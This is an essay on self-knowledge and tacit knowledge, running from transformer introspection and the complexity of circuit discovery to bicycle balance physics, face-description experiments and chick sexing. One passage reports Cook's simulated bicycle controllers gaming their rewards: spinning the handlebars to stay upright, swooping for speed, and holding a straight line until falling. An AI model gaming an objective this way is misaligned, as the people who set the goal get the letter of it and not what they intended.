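A transformer has far more weights than numbers in its running state. For example, a transformer might have 64 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. As a rule of thumb, each layer has 12 × width² weights, so the layers together have 12 × 64 × 5,120², or about 20 billion. At each position in a text, these weights act on a running state of only 5,120 numbers, or almost four million weights per number. The state therefore has no room for a copy of the weights, and no step in the calculation would put one there. A longer text provides more positions and so more room, but the calculation still doesn't copy the weights into it.

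This rules out one way of finding out about the weights, which is to read them directly. The recogniser that tells Anna from Ben shows another way. Suppose we give it a memory, a way to feed itself imaginary faces and access to its own totals. It tries three faces:

| Imaginary face (eye score, nose score) | Total |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | −1 |

The first total is the bias, 1. Raising the eye score by 1 raises the total by 3, and raising the nose score by 1 lowers it by 2. The recogniser has now computed all three of its weights, 3, −2 and 1, from these totals, without reading the weights themselves. If it had only its yes-or-no answers, it could not distinguish these weights from the same weights multiplied by ten.

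This route to self-knowledge is self-simulation, in which a system runs itself on imagined cases and observes the results. People can imagine a 2 with a vertical tail and check whether it still looks like a 2. A language model can write out a situation, take that text as input and observe how it continues the text. Self-simulation also produces a collection of inputs paired with the network's answers, which is what Hinton offered in place of the weights.

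Collecting every such pair is possible only for small tasks. The clock-arithmetic network has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so it could go through them all. But a black-and-white picture of only 20 by 20 dots has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, a 121-digit number. A vision system that simulates itself can therefore collect only a sample of the pairs, and it still has to find a rule that fits them. An outsider who can test the system faces the same problem.

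Self-simulation is also better at revealing what a system would do than how it does it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work showing that a change in training settings can make networks learn different mechanisms for the same addition task. If two such networks give the same answers, those answers alone can't show which mechanism each one uses. A report based on self-simulation can still count as introspection about what the system would answer, because the system's real weights produce the simulated answer. But if the report also described the mechanism, that part would be a guess.

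*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) replies more broadly to the worry about access, arguing that giving reasons cannot require knowledge of one's internal structure, because people have always explained and justified their actions without knowing how their brains are structured. This is right about giving reasons, but a reason can satisfy a listener and still be confabulated. We need experiments to find out whether systems without read access can give true reports about what they have learned, and some language models do report preferences that training gave them.

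### Programs that print themselves

The mathematician Stephen Kleene showed that a computer program can contain a complete description of itself without needing a description of that description, and so on for ever. According to his recursion theorem, for any computable function *f* that takes a program's text and some other input, there is a program *e* that applies *f* to its own text and that input. Running *e* on any input *x* therefore gives *f*(*e*, *x*). If *f* returns the text it receives, *e* prints its own text.

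The trick also works in English:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. It contains a quoted copy of only its first half, which the reader writes twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation. The copy does not have to include itself, which avoids the regress.

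Complete self-description is therefore possible for programs in general. The theorem guarantees that a suitable program exists, but it does not show that any particular trained network can describe itself, and ordinary training does not aim to produce a network that can. A network built to output its own weights could do so a few at a time, so the small size of its running state would not by itself prevent this. But the output would be only the long list of numbers that Hinton had in mind.

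Self-reference limits self-prediction. If an engineer wires a machine to announce its next yes-or-no answer and then give the opposite, every announcement will be wrong. Alan Turing used a similar idea to prove that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But many self-reports can still be accurate, since most systems are not wired to contradict them.

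Even a program that can read everything it has stored may be unable to explain itself. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) retells a story from the AI researcher Donald Michie about a program for a chess endgame. Its author had no complete set of rules for the endgame, so he made the computer work out what to do in every possible position. Opponents repeatedly failed to beat the program and wanted to ask it about its strategy. The program could look up the right move in any position, but neither it nor its author could explain the strategy, and nobody had a shorter account of why the moves were right. The program was a table of positions, not a neural network, so this difficulty is not limited to knowledge stored in weights.

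### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a short account exists, finding it may take too much computing. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how hard it is to find a small circuit in a multi-layer perceptron, a plain layered network that also forms part of every standard transformer. A circuit here is a subset of the network's neurons, together with the connections between them, that gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone.

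They proved that this problem is NP-hard, both for one given input and for all possible inputs. Almost all computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In practice, the time may double with each small increase in size, so the largest cases take too long to solve.

One proof by Adolfi and colleagues uses a puzzle about finding a group of people at a party who all know one another. It shows how to turn any guest list, with a record of who knows whom, into a network. This network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons exactly when *k* guests all know one another. For three guests, the circuit has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the party puzzle quickly, and that puzzle is known to be NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues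 also ruled out fast methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or as close to its size in percentage terms as one likes.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to other questions that researchers ask about networks. The table gives some of its results for a single input or a given set of inputs.

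| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the same output on its own | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons that, with activations copied from another input, produce that input's output | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
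| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron that it cannot lose | Fast |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Fast |

The hard problems stay hard even when the network is shallow. Finding a small circuit that works for every possible input is probably even harder than finding one that works for a single input. This may explain why a circuit can look right on the inputs researchers tested but fail on others.

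The results apply to any method, whether people or machines carry it out, so a network with full read access to its own weights would face the same computation as an outside engineer. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved similar results about understanding the brain's neural circuits in the study of cognition.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The networks in the proof encode party puzzles, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse. The single-input version of the circuit problem can also be converted into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that is hard in the worst case but often solvable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have helpful structure, but they doubt it because existing search methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not behave like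 the full network.

A less demanding goal is to find a circuit with at least one neuron it cannot work without. Researchers can do this by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The resulting circuit works for the chosen input, but it may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why a popular automated method, which deletes parts of a network when doing so makes little difference, sometimes gives interesting results even though it cannot reliably find the smallest circuit.

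A good verbal description doesn't have to come from the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues understood their network by spotting waves that ran through most of it. In the layer they examined, 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a single frequency. A minimal circuit is only a list of neurons and connections, and someone would still have to work out what they do before putting it into words.

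## Bicycle riding: what riders say, what physics says and what controllers need

According to the rule Polanyi printed for steering out of a fall, a rider who starts to tip should steer towards the side she is falling to, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by her angle of lean. The rule is correct and follows from a short derivation in mechanics, though it leaves out much of what cyclists do.

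### The balance of a steady turn

Treat the rider and bicycle as a single weight of mass *m*, at a distance *h* from the line where the tyres touch the road, leaning at an angle θ from the vertical. Gravity tips the weight further over, with a turning effect of *mgh* sin θ, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². On a curve of radius *r* at speed *v*, the rider also feels an outward pull of *mv*²/*r*, which tips the weight back up with a turning effect of *m*(*v*²/*r*)*h* cos θ. The lean stays constant when the two effects are equal:

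*g* sin θ = (*v*²/*r*) cos θ, so 1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

The left side, 1/*r*, is the curvature of the path. Mass and height cancel out, so a child and an adult need the same curve. For small angles, tan θ is approximately θ in radians, and replacing tan θ with θ gives Polanyi's version.

If a rider leans 5°, *g* tan θ is 0.858 m/s². At 5 m/s, an easy cycling speed, the turning radius is 25 ÷ 0.858, or about 29 m. At 2.5 m/s it is 6.25 ÷ 0.858, or about 7.3 m. If the wheels touch the road a metre apart, the front wheel has to point about 2° from straight ahead at 5 m/s and about 8° at 2.5 m/s. This is why people riding very slowly have to swing the handlebars so much.

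A rider who followed the rule exactly would never get upright again, because the formula gives the curve on which the two effects cancel. A bicycle leaning at 5° would stay at 5°. To recover, she has to turn more tightly than the rule prescribes and then ease off as she rises, and the rule doesn't specify by how much. If the bicycle is already tipping further when she applies the rule, it keeps tipping at the same rate.

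Delay makes this worse, because a bicycle falls faster the further it leans. If the weight is about a metre up and nobody steers, a lean of 1° grows to about 11° in one second. If a rider takes a second to work out the right curve for her lean, the lean will have changed by the time she finishes.

### Turning right by steering left

Polanyi's rule starts with a bicycle that is already leaning, and so it does not say how to begin a turn. Riders begin one by countersteering, which means steering briefly the wrong way. A right turn goes like this:

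1. The rider pushes the handlebars slightly to the left, and the front wheel steers left.
2. The tyres move to the left while most of her weight carries on straight ahead. The tyres are no longer underneath her, and the bicycle leans to the right.
3. The lean makes the front wheel of an ordinary bicycle swing round to the right, against her push.
4. The bicycle follows a curve to the right and settles where the curve matches the lean. For a 5° lean, the tyres have ended up about 9 cm to the left of her weight.
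5. To come out of the turn, she steers further to the right for a moment. This brings the tyres back underneath her, and the bicycle straightens up.

The push in the first step can be very small, and a rider can also start the lean with her body. If she bends her upper body to the left, the bicycle tilts to the right and steers itself to the right, which is how people turn with no hands. So a rider who says she turns by leaning may be partly right.

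In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook (2004) describes discovering countersteering by accident. He had built a simulated bicycle that a person could ride with a keyboard, and he expected it to be easy because he could ride a real one. Instead he had to learn from scratch, and when he found that he had to push the handlebars left to go right, he suspected a bug in the simulator. The simulation left out the rider's leaning and the sensations of movement, so he lacked some of what he normally relied on. Even so, he had evidently ridden for years without knowing which way he pushed the handlebars.

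Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles before aeroplanes, informally asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left and never found one who got all the facts right at first. Nearly all of them said that they turned the handlebars to the left. When he questioned them further, some agreed that they first turned the handlebars a little to the right. Those riders may have noticed something they had previously overlooked, or they may have given in to a persistent expert. To find out which, someone would have to record the handlebars during a turn and compare the recording with the rider's description.

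### Riders who cannot draw a bicycle

Psychologists have better evidence on whether people understand the bicycle itself. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She then asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that poor drawing would not count against them. She recorded only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle, such as a chain that went round both wheels.

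| Who took the test | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts, told beforehand to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |

The error rate rose in the second test despite the hint, which Lawson attributes largely to a higher proportion of women in that group, since women made more errors than men throughout. Lack of contact with bicycles does not explain the results. Of the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle. One person who cycled most days drew both the frame and the chain wrongly. When another 58 non-experts could look at a real bicycle during the test, the error rates fell to 16% for drawing and 12% for the pictures, so most people in the earlier groups had probably understood the task.

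In the first two groups, 12% and 23% of people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back wheel, which would make steering impossible. Nearly all of them could presumably stay upright on a bicycle, which riders do by steering.

But Lawson was testing knowledge of a machine, and riding requires little of that. A cyclist has to know that pushing down on the front pedal moves her forward, but she doesn't have to know where the chain goes. Someone could fail the drawing test and still describe accurately how she keeps her balance, while a bicycle mechanic could pass it without being able to describe this at all. The study is good evidence that people can use something for years without being able to explain it, and that they overestimate how well they could, but it is weak evidence about whether riders have access to their own skill.

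### What physicists got wrong

Physicists have studied the bicycle since the nineteenth century, and they too have often explained it badly. *Linearized dynamics equations for the balance and steer of a bicycle* (Meijaard, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2007) reviewed this work and found only two points that everyone could rely on. The first is that a rider can balance by turning the front wheel towards the side she is falling to, much as someone balances a broom on an open hand by moving the hand under it. The second is that some bicycles can balance without a rider. If pushed to about 6 m/s, they steady themselves and keep rolling until they slow down too much.

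The second point is much harder to explain. Meijaard and colleagues used a model with four rigid parts (two wheels, the frame with the rider fixed to it, and the front fork with the handlebars) and 25 measurements, such as lengths, masses and angles. For small angles its motion obeys

**M**q̈ + *v***C**₁q̇ + (*g***K**₀ + *v*²**K**₂)q = f

Here q stands for two angles, the lean of the frame and the steering of the front wheel. One dot means how fast they are changing, and two dots mean how fast that rate is changing. The letter f stands for outside forces, such as a hand on the handlebars. Each bold letter is a two-by-two table of numbers calculated from the 25 measurements, and the four tables contain only 11 independent numbers in total. When nobody touches the handlebars, f is zero, and the equation gives the speeds at which a wobble dies away. For Meijaard and colleagues' example bicycle,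 these speeds range from about 4.3 to 6.0 m/s.

Earlier researchers had found about thirty models of this general kind, and many contained mistakes. Most of the models' creators didn't know of most of the other models. When Meijaard and colleagues wrote, more than a century after the first attempts, they knew of no standard journal article in English that gave the complete equations correctly. They derived theirs by hand in two ways and checked them against two computer simulations. Builders had made good bicycles without the equations, arriving at something close to the modern design by 1890 through trial and error.

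The usual short explanations were also wrong. One credited the spinning front wheel, which acts as a gyroscope and turns towards a lean. Another credited trail, which is how far behind the steering axis the front wheel touches the ground. The wheels of a shopping trolley trail behind their pivots in the same way. In Scientific American's *A Bicycle Built for None*, the engineer Mont Hubbard recalls that people had called each effect essential.

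In *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (2011), Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues describe a bicycle they built without either effect. Discs above its small wheels spin backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect, and its front wheel touches the ground 4 mm ahead of the steering axis, which removes the caster effect. When they pushed it to more than 2.3 m/s and then knocked it sideways, it recovered and rolled on upright. They also found sign errors in the best-known proof that self-stability requires gyroscopic action, which the mathematician Felix Klein and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld had published a century earlier.

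Kooijman and colleagues can partly explain why their bicycle steers into a fall. The weight at the front is lower than the weight on the frame, and a low weight topples faster than a high one, as a pencil standing on end falls faster than a broom. The front therefore tends to fall faster than the frame, which turns the steering into the fall. But steering into a fall is not enough to guarantee recovery, and they found no simple reason why the bicycle steers by the right amount at the right moment. For each simple condition they thought might guarantee stability, they found a design that met it and still fell over.

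They did find one simple thing that holds for every self-stable bicycle in the model. Keeping it in a steady right turn takes a push to the left on the handlebars. This is easy to get wrong even after careful thought. Cook writes that a constant gentle push to the left keeps the bicycle turning right, but writes in the next sentence that maintaining the turn takes a gentle push to the right.

The equation states how a rigid bicycle balances at small angles, so these mistakes don't show that balancing can't be described in words or symbols. The mistakes came from trying to shorten the equation. But the equation doesn't describe what riders know. Meijaard and colleagues treat the rider as a dead weight bolted to the frame and say that their model is needlessly complex for understanding how a rider steers. Their work is relevant to skill mainly because it shows how much of the balancing a bicycle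 does by itself. Experimental bicycles that people find hard to ride also tend to be bad at balancing on their own, so a description of what the rider does need not include everything that keeps the bicycle and rider upright.

### A controller built from what riders said

The procedure a rider follows may be quite short. After learning to ride his simulated bicycle, Cook wanted a program that could ride it, and he tried two ways of deriving one from the people who had practised. One was to record their rides and look for correlations among sixteen quantities, including lean, heading and the push on the handlebars. This helped very little. The push was closely correlated with how fast the bicycle was turning, but a controller has to respond to the lean, and nothing in the recordings showed that lean was the important quantity.

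He also asked the riders what they were doing, and their answers were much more useful. They had arrived at similar methods, all based on watching the angle of lean and carefully adjusting it. Cook turned these descriptions into a controller with two artificial neurons, which worked almost immediately:

γ_d = σ(*c*₁θ_d − *c*₁θ)

τ = *c*₂γ_d − *c*₂γ − *c*₃γ̇

In these equations θ is the bicycle's heading (not its lean, as it was earlier), and θ_d is the desired heading. The first neuron multiplies the difference between them by a constant to get a desired lean, γ_d, which σ keeps from getting too large. The second neuron compares the desired lean with the actual lean, γ, adjusts for how fast the lean is already changing, γ̇, and outputs a push on the handlebars, τ. A positive push increases the lean, so to lean further right the controller pushes left.

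The table tracks a 30° right turn. The constants (*c*₁ = 0.5, *c*₂ = 1, *c*₃ = 0.5, and a limit of 10° on the desired lean) were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not Cook's.

| Moment | Still to turn | Desired lean | Actual lean | Lean changing by | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30° | 10° | 0° | 0°/s | 10 to the left |
| Tipping into the turn | 28° | 10° | 6° | 12°/s | 4 − 6 = −2, so 2 to the right |
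| Middle of the turn | 16° | 8° | 7° | 0°/s | 1 to the left |
| Coming out | 4° | 2° | 6° | 0°/s | −4, so 4 to the right |

The controller countersteers at the start, although countersteering appears in neither line. It also does two things that Polanyi's rule left out. The *c*₂ term corrects the lean instead of just holding it, and the *c*₃ term slows the bicycle down before it tips too far. Neither line uses the bicycle's speed, weight or dimensions, and the exact values of the constants matter little.

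Cook did not have to write the equations for his bicycle, because a general physics simulator calculated its motion from a description of its parts. In *Replicating 'It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle'*, a programmer who later set out to recreate the controller found a ready-made simulator much easier to use than the published equations.

The two lines can be read aloud in half a minute. They are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can state any way of riding a bicycle, but only for a simulated bicycle, since Cook did not build a real one. His controller also does not damp the wobbles that come from riding too slowly or turning too sharply. He thought damping them would probably take a third neuron.

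It is less clear whether the riders' descriptions also state what the riders knew. The descriptions must have been roughly right about what matters, because a network based on them kept the bicycle up, which is a far harder test than sounding plausible. But the network could travel in a precise direction at once, which none of the riders ever managed, so it cannot be an exact copy of what they were doing. The riders had also only just learned a slow and unfamiliar task by thinking about it, and Cook believed this was why they could describe it. Someone who learned to ride at five may have much less to report. Cook also didn't test whether the riders were introspecting or had worked out a good theory by watching the screen, which an onlooker could have done too.

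### Controllers that learn by falling over

Other engineers have let the machine learn its own method. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used it in 1998 to teach a program to ride a simulated bicycle. By Cook's account, the program still could not ride in a straight line after about 1,700 practice rides. It needed thousands more to learn to ride towards a goal, and even then it rode unsteadily.

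Cook's own experiment of this kind shows how hard it can be to say what good riding is, apart from how to do it. He gave a controller access to the simulator, so that at each step it could test pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing, then choose the action that kept the bicycle upright longest. The controller succeeded by almost stopping and spinning the handlebars in circles. When Cook rewarded speed, the bicycle swooped from side to side, because each swoop made it briefly faster. When he rewarded a straight path, it rode perfectly straight and fell over at once. People who ask a child to "ride properly" rule out all these behaviours without noticing.

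Reinforcement learning has improved greatly since then. In 2025 the Robotics and AI Institute in Massachusetts demonstrated the Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a robot bicycle that learned to ride and jump through reinforcement learning in simulation. Such a machine counts against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument, which ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* repeats, that machines cannot match experts because experts cannot say what rules they follow, if they follow any. Dreyfus thought that machines that learn from feedback would fail too.

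A machine can have a skill that nobody has put into words. When a robot learns to ride a bicycle, what it learned is stored in its weights, and someone would still have to decode them to explain how it rides. Cook's controller and a trained robot can both keep a bicycle upright, but only Cook's controller came with an explanation, because a person wrote it.

### A bicycle that steers backwards

The engineer Destin Sandlin made a video about a bicycle with a gear that reverses the steering, so that turning the handlebars left turns the front wheel right. The rule for riding it is simply to do the opposite of what you normally do with the handlebars. Sandlin understood the rule but couldn't ride the bicycle, and neither could anyone else who tried. ACM Ubiquity reports that he practised every day for eight months before he could ride it. His young son took two weeks. When Sandlin went back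 to an ordinary bicycle, he couldn't ride it at first, but he recovered the skill in about 15 minutes.

Adding a minus sign at the front of the second line of Cook's controller would make the change that took Sandlin eight months. An engineer can write the new rule directly into the controller, but a person who is told the rule can't directly rewrite the neural connections he uses to steer. Ryle, Stanley and Williamson would all have expected this.

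The story is an anecdote about one man and his son, and it may exaggerate how useless instructions are. Sandlin had to overcome a habit built up over decades, which a complete beginner would not have. Some beginners report that a one-sentence instruction helped. One man who learned in his late teens or later was told to turn the wheel towards the side the bicycle was falling to, and he remembers riding within the hour. Another adult taught himself without instruction and needed three weeks to ride confidently in heavy traffic. The two men were learning to do slightly different things, and neither kept records. A fair test would give the instruction to half of a group of beginners and time them all.

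### Bicycling on the Moon

In "Bicycling on the Moon" (2007), Collins suggests that people could cycle by written rules if everything happened slowly enough, the way they assemble furniture from a leaflet. He thinks riders' inability to use a rule reflects the limits of their bodies and shows little about knowledge. He later added that a robot with fast reactions might be able to cycle by rules on Earth. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's complaint that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is".

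Riding on the Moon would not help much. Its gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, and the time a bicycle takes to fall is inversely proportional to the square root of gravity, so a lean that grows from 1° to 11° in one second on Earth would take about two and a half seconds there. To stretch that to half a minute, which might be long enough to do the calculation, the rider would need gravity 900 times weaker than the Earth's, and she would have to ride at a thirtieth of her usual speed to keep to the same curves. She would also do better with Cook's rule than with Polanyi's, which would at best hold her at a constant lean. With those changes the argument seems right, because a person with enough time could follow Cook's two lines, and the simulated bicycle shows that they are sufficient for riding.

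The best reply to Collins is Thornton's (2013) argument in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Collins describes the task of riding and not the rider's knowledge of how to do it. If an engineer in another country gets a robot to follow a formula, Collins concludes that bicycle riding is "not quite so tacit after all". But human cyclists still ride as they did before and can say no more about it. Thornton calls the robot's supposed effect on their knowledge "action at a distance". He makes the same point about typing. A fast typist, a beginner who hunts for each key and a machine can all produce the same page, but the fast typist knows where the keys are without being able to recite their positions, the beginner has to look, and the machine, in Thornton's view, knows nothing.

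Collins could answer that he only wanted to know which tasks can be made explicit in principle. Stephen Henry sees the dispute in roughly this way in an article for the Polanyi Society. He says Collins sorts knowledge by whether anyone could make it explicit, whereas Polanyi was writing about the act of knowing. Collins also doesn't claim that slowing things down would make all of cycling explicit. He treats riding in traffic as collective knowledge because it depends on what drivers and cyclists in a particular place expect of each other, and a rider wouldn't learn those expectations just by having more time.

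Thornton's objection defeats any argument that infers what a rider can say from a robot's success. The objection is weaker if the rider uses the same rule as the robot, because then the words would state her own knowledge even though she could not have produced them. Staying upright doesn't show that they use the same rule, since different rules can keep a bicycle up. To find out, someone would have to push riders sideways without warning, measure how they turn the handlebars over the next second, and check whether their response depends on the lean and its rate of change as in Cook's second line.

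## Experiments on what people can report about recognition and learned judgment

People's descriptions of what they recognize are easier to test than their descriptions of how to ride a bicycle. An experimenter can give one person's description of a face to someone else and count how often the reader picks out the right person. Slow reactions do not spoil this test, as they might if a novice were trying to ride a bicycle by following instructions.

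### Putting a face into words

Describing a face in words can make it harder to recognize, much as Polanyi's pianist loses his fluency when he concentrates on his fingers. This effect is known as verbal overshadowing. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, half of them wrote down what the robber looked like while the other half did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to find the robber among eight photographs. He was picked out by 28 of the 44 people who had not described him, but by only 17 of the 44 who had.

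With groups this small, the true effect could be much larger or smaller than 25 percentage points. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories and published the results in *Registered Replication Report*. Their instructions mistakenly put the description right after the video instead of just before the lineup. After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the 31 repeated the experiment in the intended order.

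| Order of events | Found the robber after describing him | Found him without describing him | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute puzzle, lineup | 51% | 55% | −4 (−7 to −1) |
| Video, 20-minute puzzle, description, lineup | 38% | 54% | −16 (−20 to −12) |

All 22 laboratories found that the description made identification worse when it came just before the lineup. When it came straight after the video, no single laboratory had a clear result, and a small effect appeared only in the pooled data. The comparison can't show which delay matters, because moving the description changes both the wait before writing it and the wait between writing it and seeing the lineup. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports the effect with new materials, so it isn't peculiar to this one video. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin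 and Schooler, 2008) lists similar findings for colours, music and voices.

People who described the robber may have identified him less often because the writing task made them more cautious, not because they remembered him less well. He was in every lineup, so answering "not present" more often would have been enough to lower their scores. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, therefore added lineups without the robber. Among 717 people who did the tasks in the first order, those who had described him could tell him from innocent men about as well as those who had not. Among 770 who did them in the second order, with the description later, describing him cut correct identifications from 62% to 38%, while mistaken identifications of an innocent suspect fell only from an estimated 9% to 7%. Describing the robber late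 therefore made people worse at telling him from other men, as well as more cautious.

Wilson and colleagues suspect that after twenty minutes people have forgotten what was distinctive about the robber, write something that would fit most of the men in the lineup, and then rely on what they have written. To test this, the researchers gave descriptions to 128 students who had not seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Students who read a description written straight after the video chose him 14% of the time, and those who read a later one chose him 3% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 12.5% of the time. The descriptions were therefore almost useless to strangers, although about half of the writers who were shown the robber's photograph had recognised him.

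The memory of a face seems to survive being described. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, point to another of the 1990 experiments, in which making people answer quickly reduced the harm from describing the face. According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research suggests that describing a face makes people attend to details for a while but doesn't change the stored memory. If so, people recognise faces partly by something their descriptions leave out, though other descriptions might include it. The participants were also asked what the robber looked like, not how they would recognise him.

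The participants had also seen a stranger for less than a minute. Polanyi was writing about faces we know well, and *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that people recognise these much more reliably. These experiments don't show how well someone could describe an old friend.

Verbal descriptions of faces are more useful when nobody has to remember the face. In *Let's talk about faces*, Tyler, Towler and colleagues (2022) seated 51 pairs of students with a screen between partners. Each student saw one photograph, and the pair had to decide, by talking, whether their photographs showed the same person. They were right 72.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Students who could see both photographs were right 81.3% of the time. The whole gap came from photographs of different people who looked alike, which the pairs judged correctly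 58% of the time and the students who saw both photographs 77% of the time. When the photographs showed the same person, the pairs did as well as the students who saw both.

Tyler and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which readers could not question the person who wrote the description. Readers did only a little better than guessing, choosing the right face from five 27% of the time in one study and from ten 23% of the time in the other. The students could ask questions such as "how thick are the eyebrows?", which may explain some of their success, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In two further studies, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces were also better than others at describing them and at using descriptions. This is weak evidence that recognising faces and describing them draw on some of the same knowledge.

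### Sexing day-old chicks

Hatcheries want to get rid of male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb appears only after about a month. Professional chick sexers can sort a thousand day-old birds an hour by glancing at a pinhead-sized bump inside each bird's vent. Philosophers and psychologists like the example because, according to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), the experts claim that they often have no idea how they decide. One sexer in Horsey's paper, also quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

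In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to put into words how experts tell male chicks from female ones. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over fifty years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. A bump in the circled areas was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that the difference could be used to tell the sexes apart. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

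Biederman and Shiffrar then put the rule on a single sheet of paper, with sketches, that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to look between the ends of the two large side lobes or just above them. A male's bump would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. They tested 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks twice on the photographs, and gave about half of them the sheet between the two tests.

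| Who judged the 18 photographs | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professionals | 72% | (one attempt only) |

The professional chick sexers had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, but novices beat them on the photographs after a minute's reading. The photographs put the professionals at a disadvantage, because most showed rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can squeeze an unclear bump to see its shape better. On live chicks, the professionals reported accuracy above 99%.

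After reading the sheet, the novices found mostly the same photographs hard as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' difficulty with each photograph rose from 0.21 before the novices read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that the sheet states much of what the professionals were using, although any method based on the shape of the bump would probably work poorly on the same unclear pictures.

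The rule doesn't state everything chick sexers know. Sexers took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and about three years to reach their best, and they spent much of that time learning rare types that the rule doesn't fit. These types matter commercially. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and took back 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that novices with the instruction sheet would get 89.8% of photographs right on an ordinary mix of types. At that rate, a novice would lose about $27 on every thousand birds.

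Even so, this is the best evidence that a supposedly indescribable kind of recognition can largely be put into words, and that other people can use the description. None of the sexers remembered seeing such diagrams in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Carlson and the psychologists worked out the description together: he knew where to look, and they knew how to describe a contour. His case therefore fits the milder claims about tacit knowledge, that nobody had stated it or that the person who had it could not state it without help, much better than the claim that nobody ever could.

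### Reasons for a choice

Chick sexers can check a doubtful answer by cutting open the bird. Psychologists have no similar check on someone's explanation of why she preferred one thing to another, so they have looked for choices whose causes they could control.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 12% of shoppers chose the leftmost, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

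Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They said that people who are asked to explain a choice draw on common beliefs about what usually influences such choices. Their account explains why the reasons people give are sometimes right. If it is true, an outsider who shares those beliefs but never made the choice should be able to give the same reasons.

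They tested this with an experiment about a job applicant. Participants read her file and rated her on qualities such as intelligence and flexibility. The experimenters varied the file so that only some participants read, for example, that she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the file guessed how much such details would affect somebody's ratings. The two sets of answers were almost the same. Both were accurate about what affected the ratings of intelligence and mostly inaccurate about what affected the other ratings.

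This is the right kind of comparison for distinguishing introspection from a plausible guess. The printer that always prints "The eyes decided it" does no better than an observer who assumes that eyes usually matter. But matching answers don't prove that participants were guessing too, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant saw only one version of the file. The experimenters could calculate the coffee's effect by comparing groups, but a participant had nothing to compare her rating with. The experimenters also didn't know what had happened in any one person's mind.

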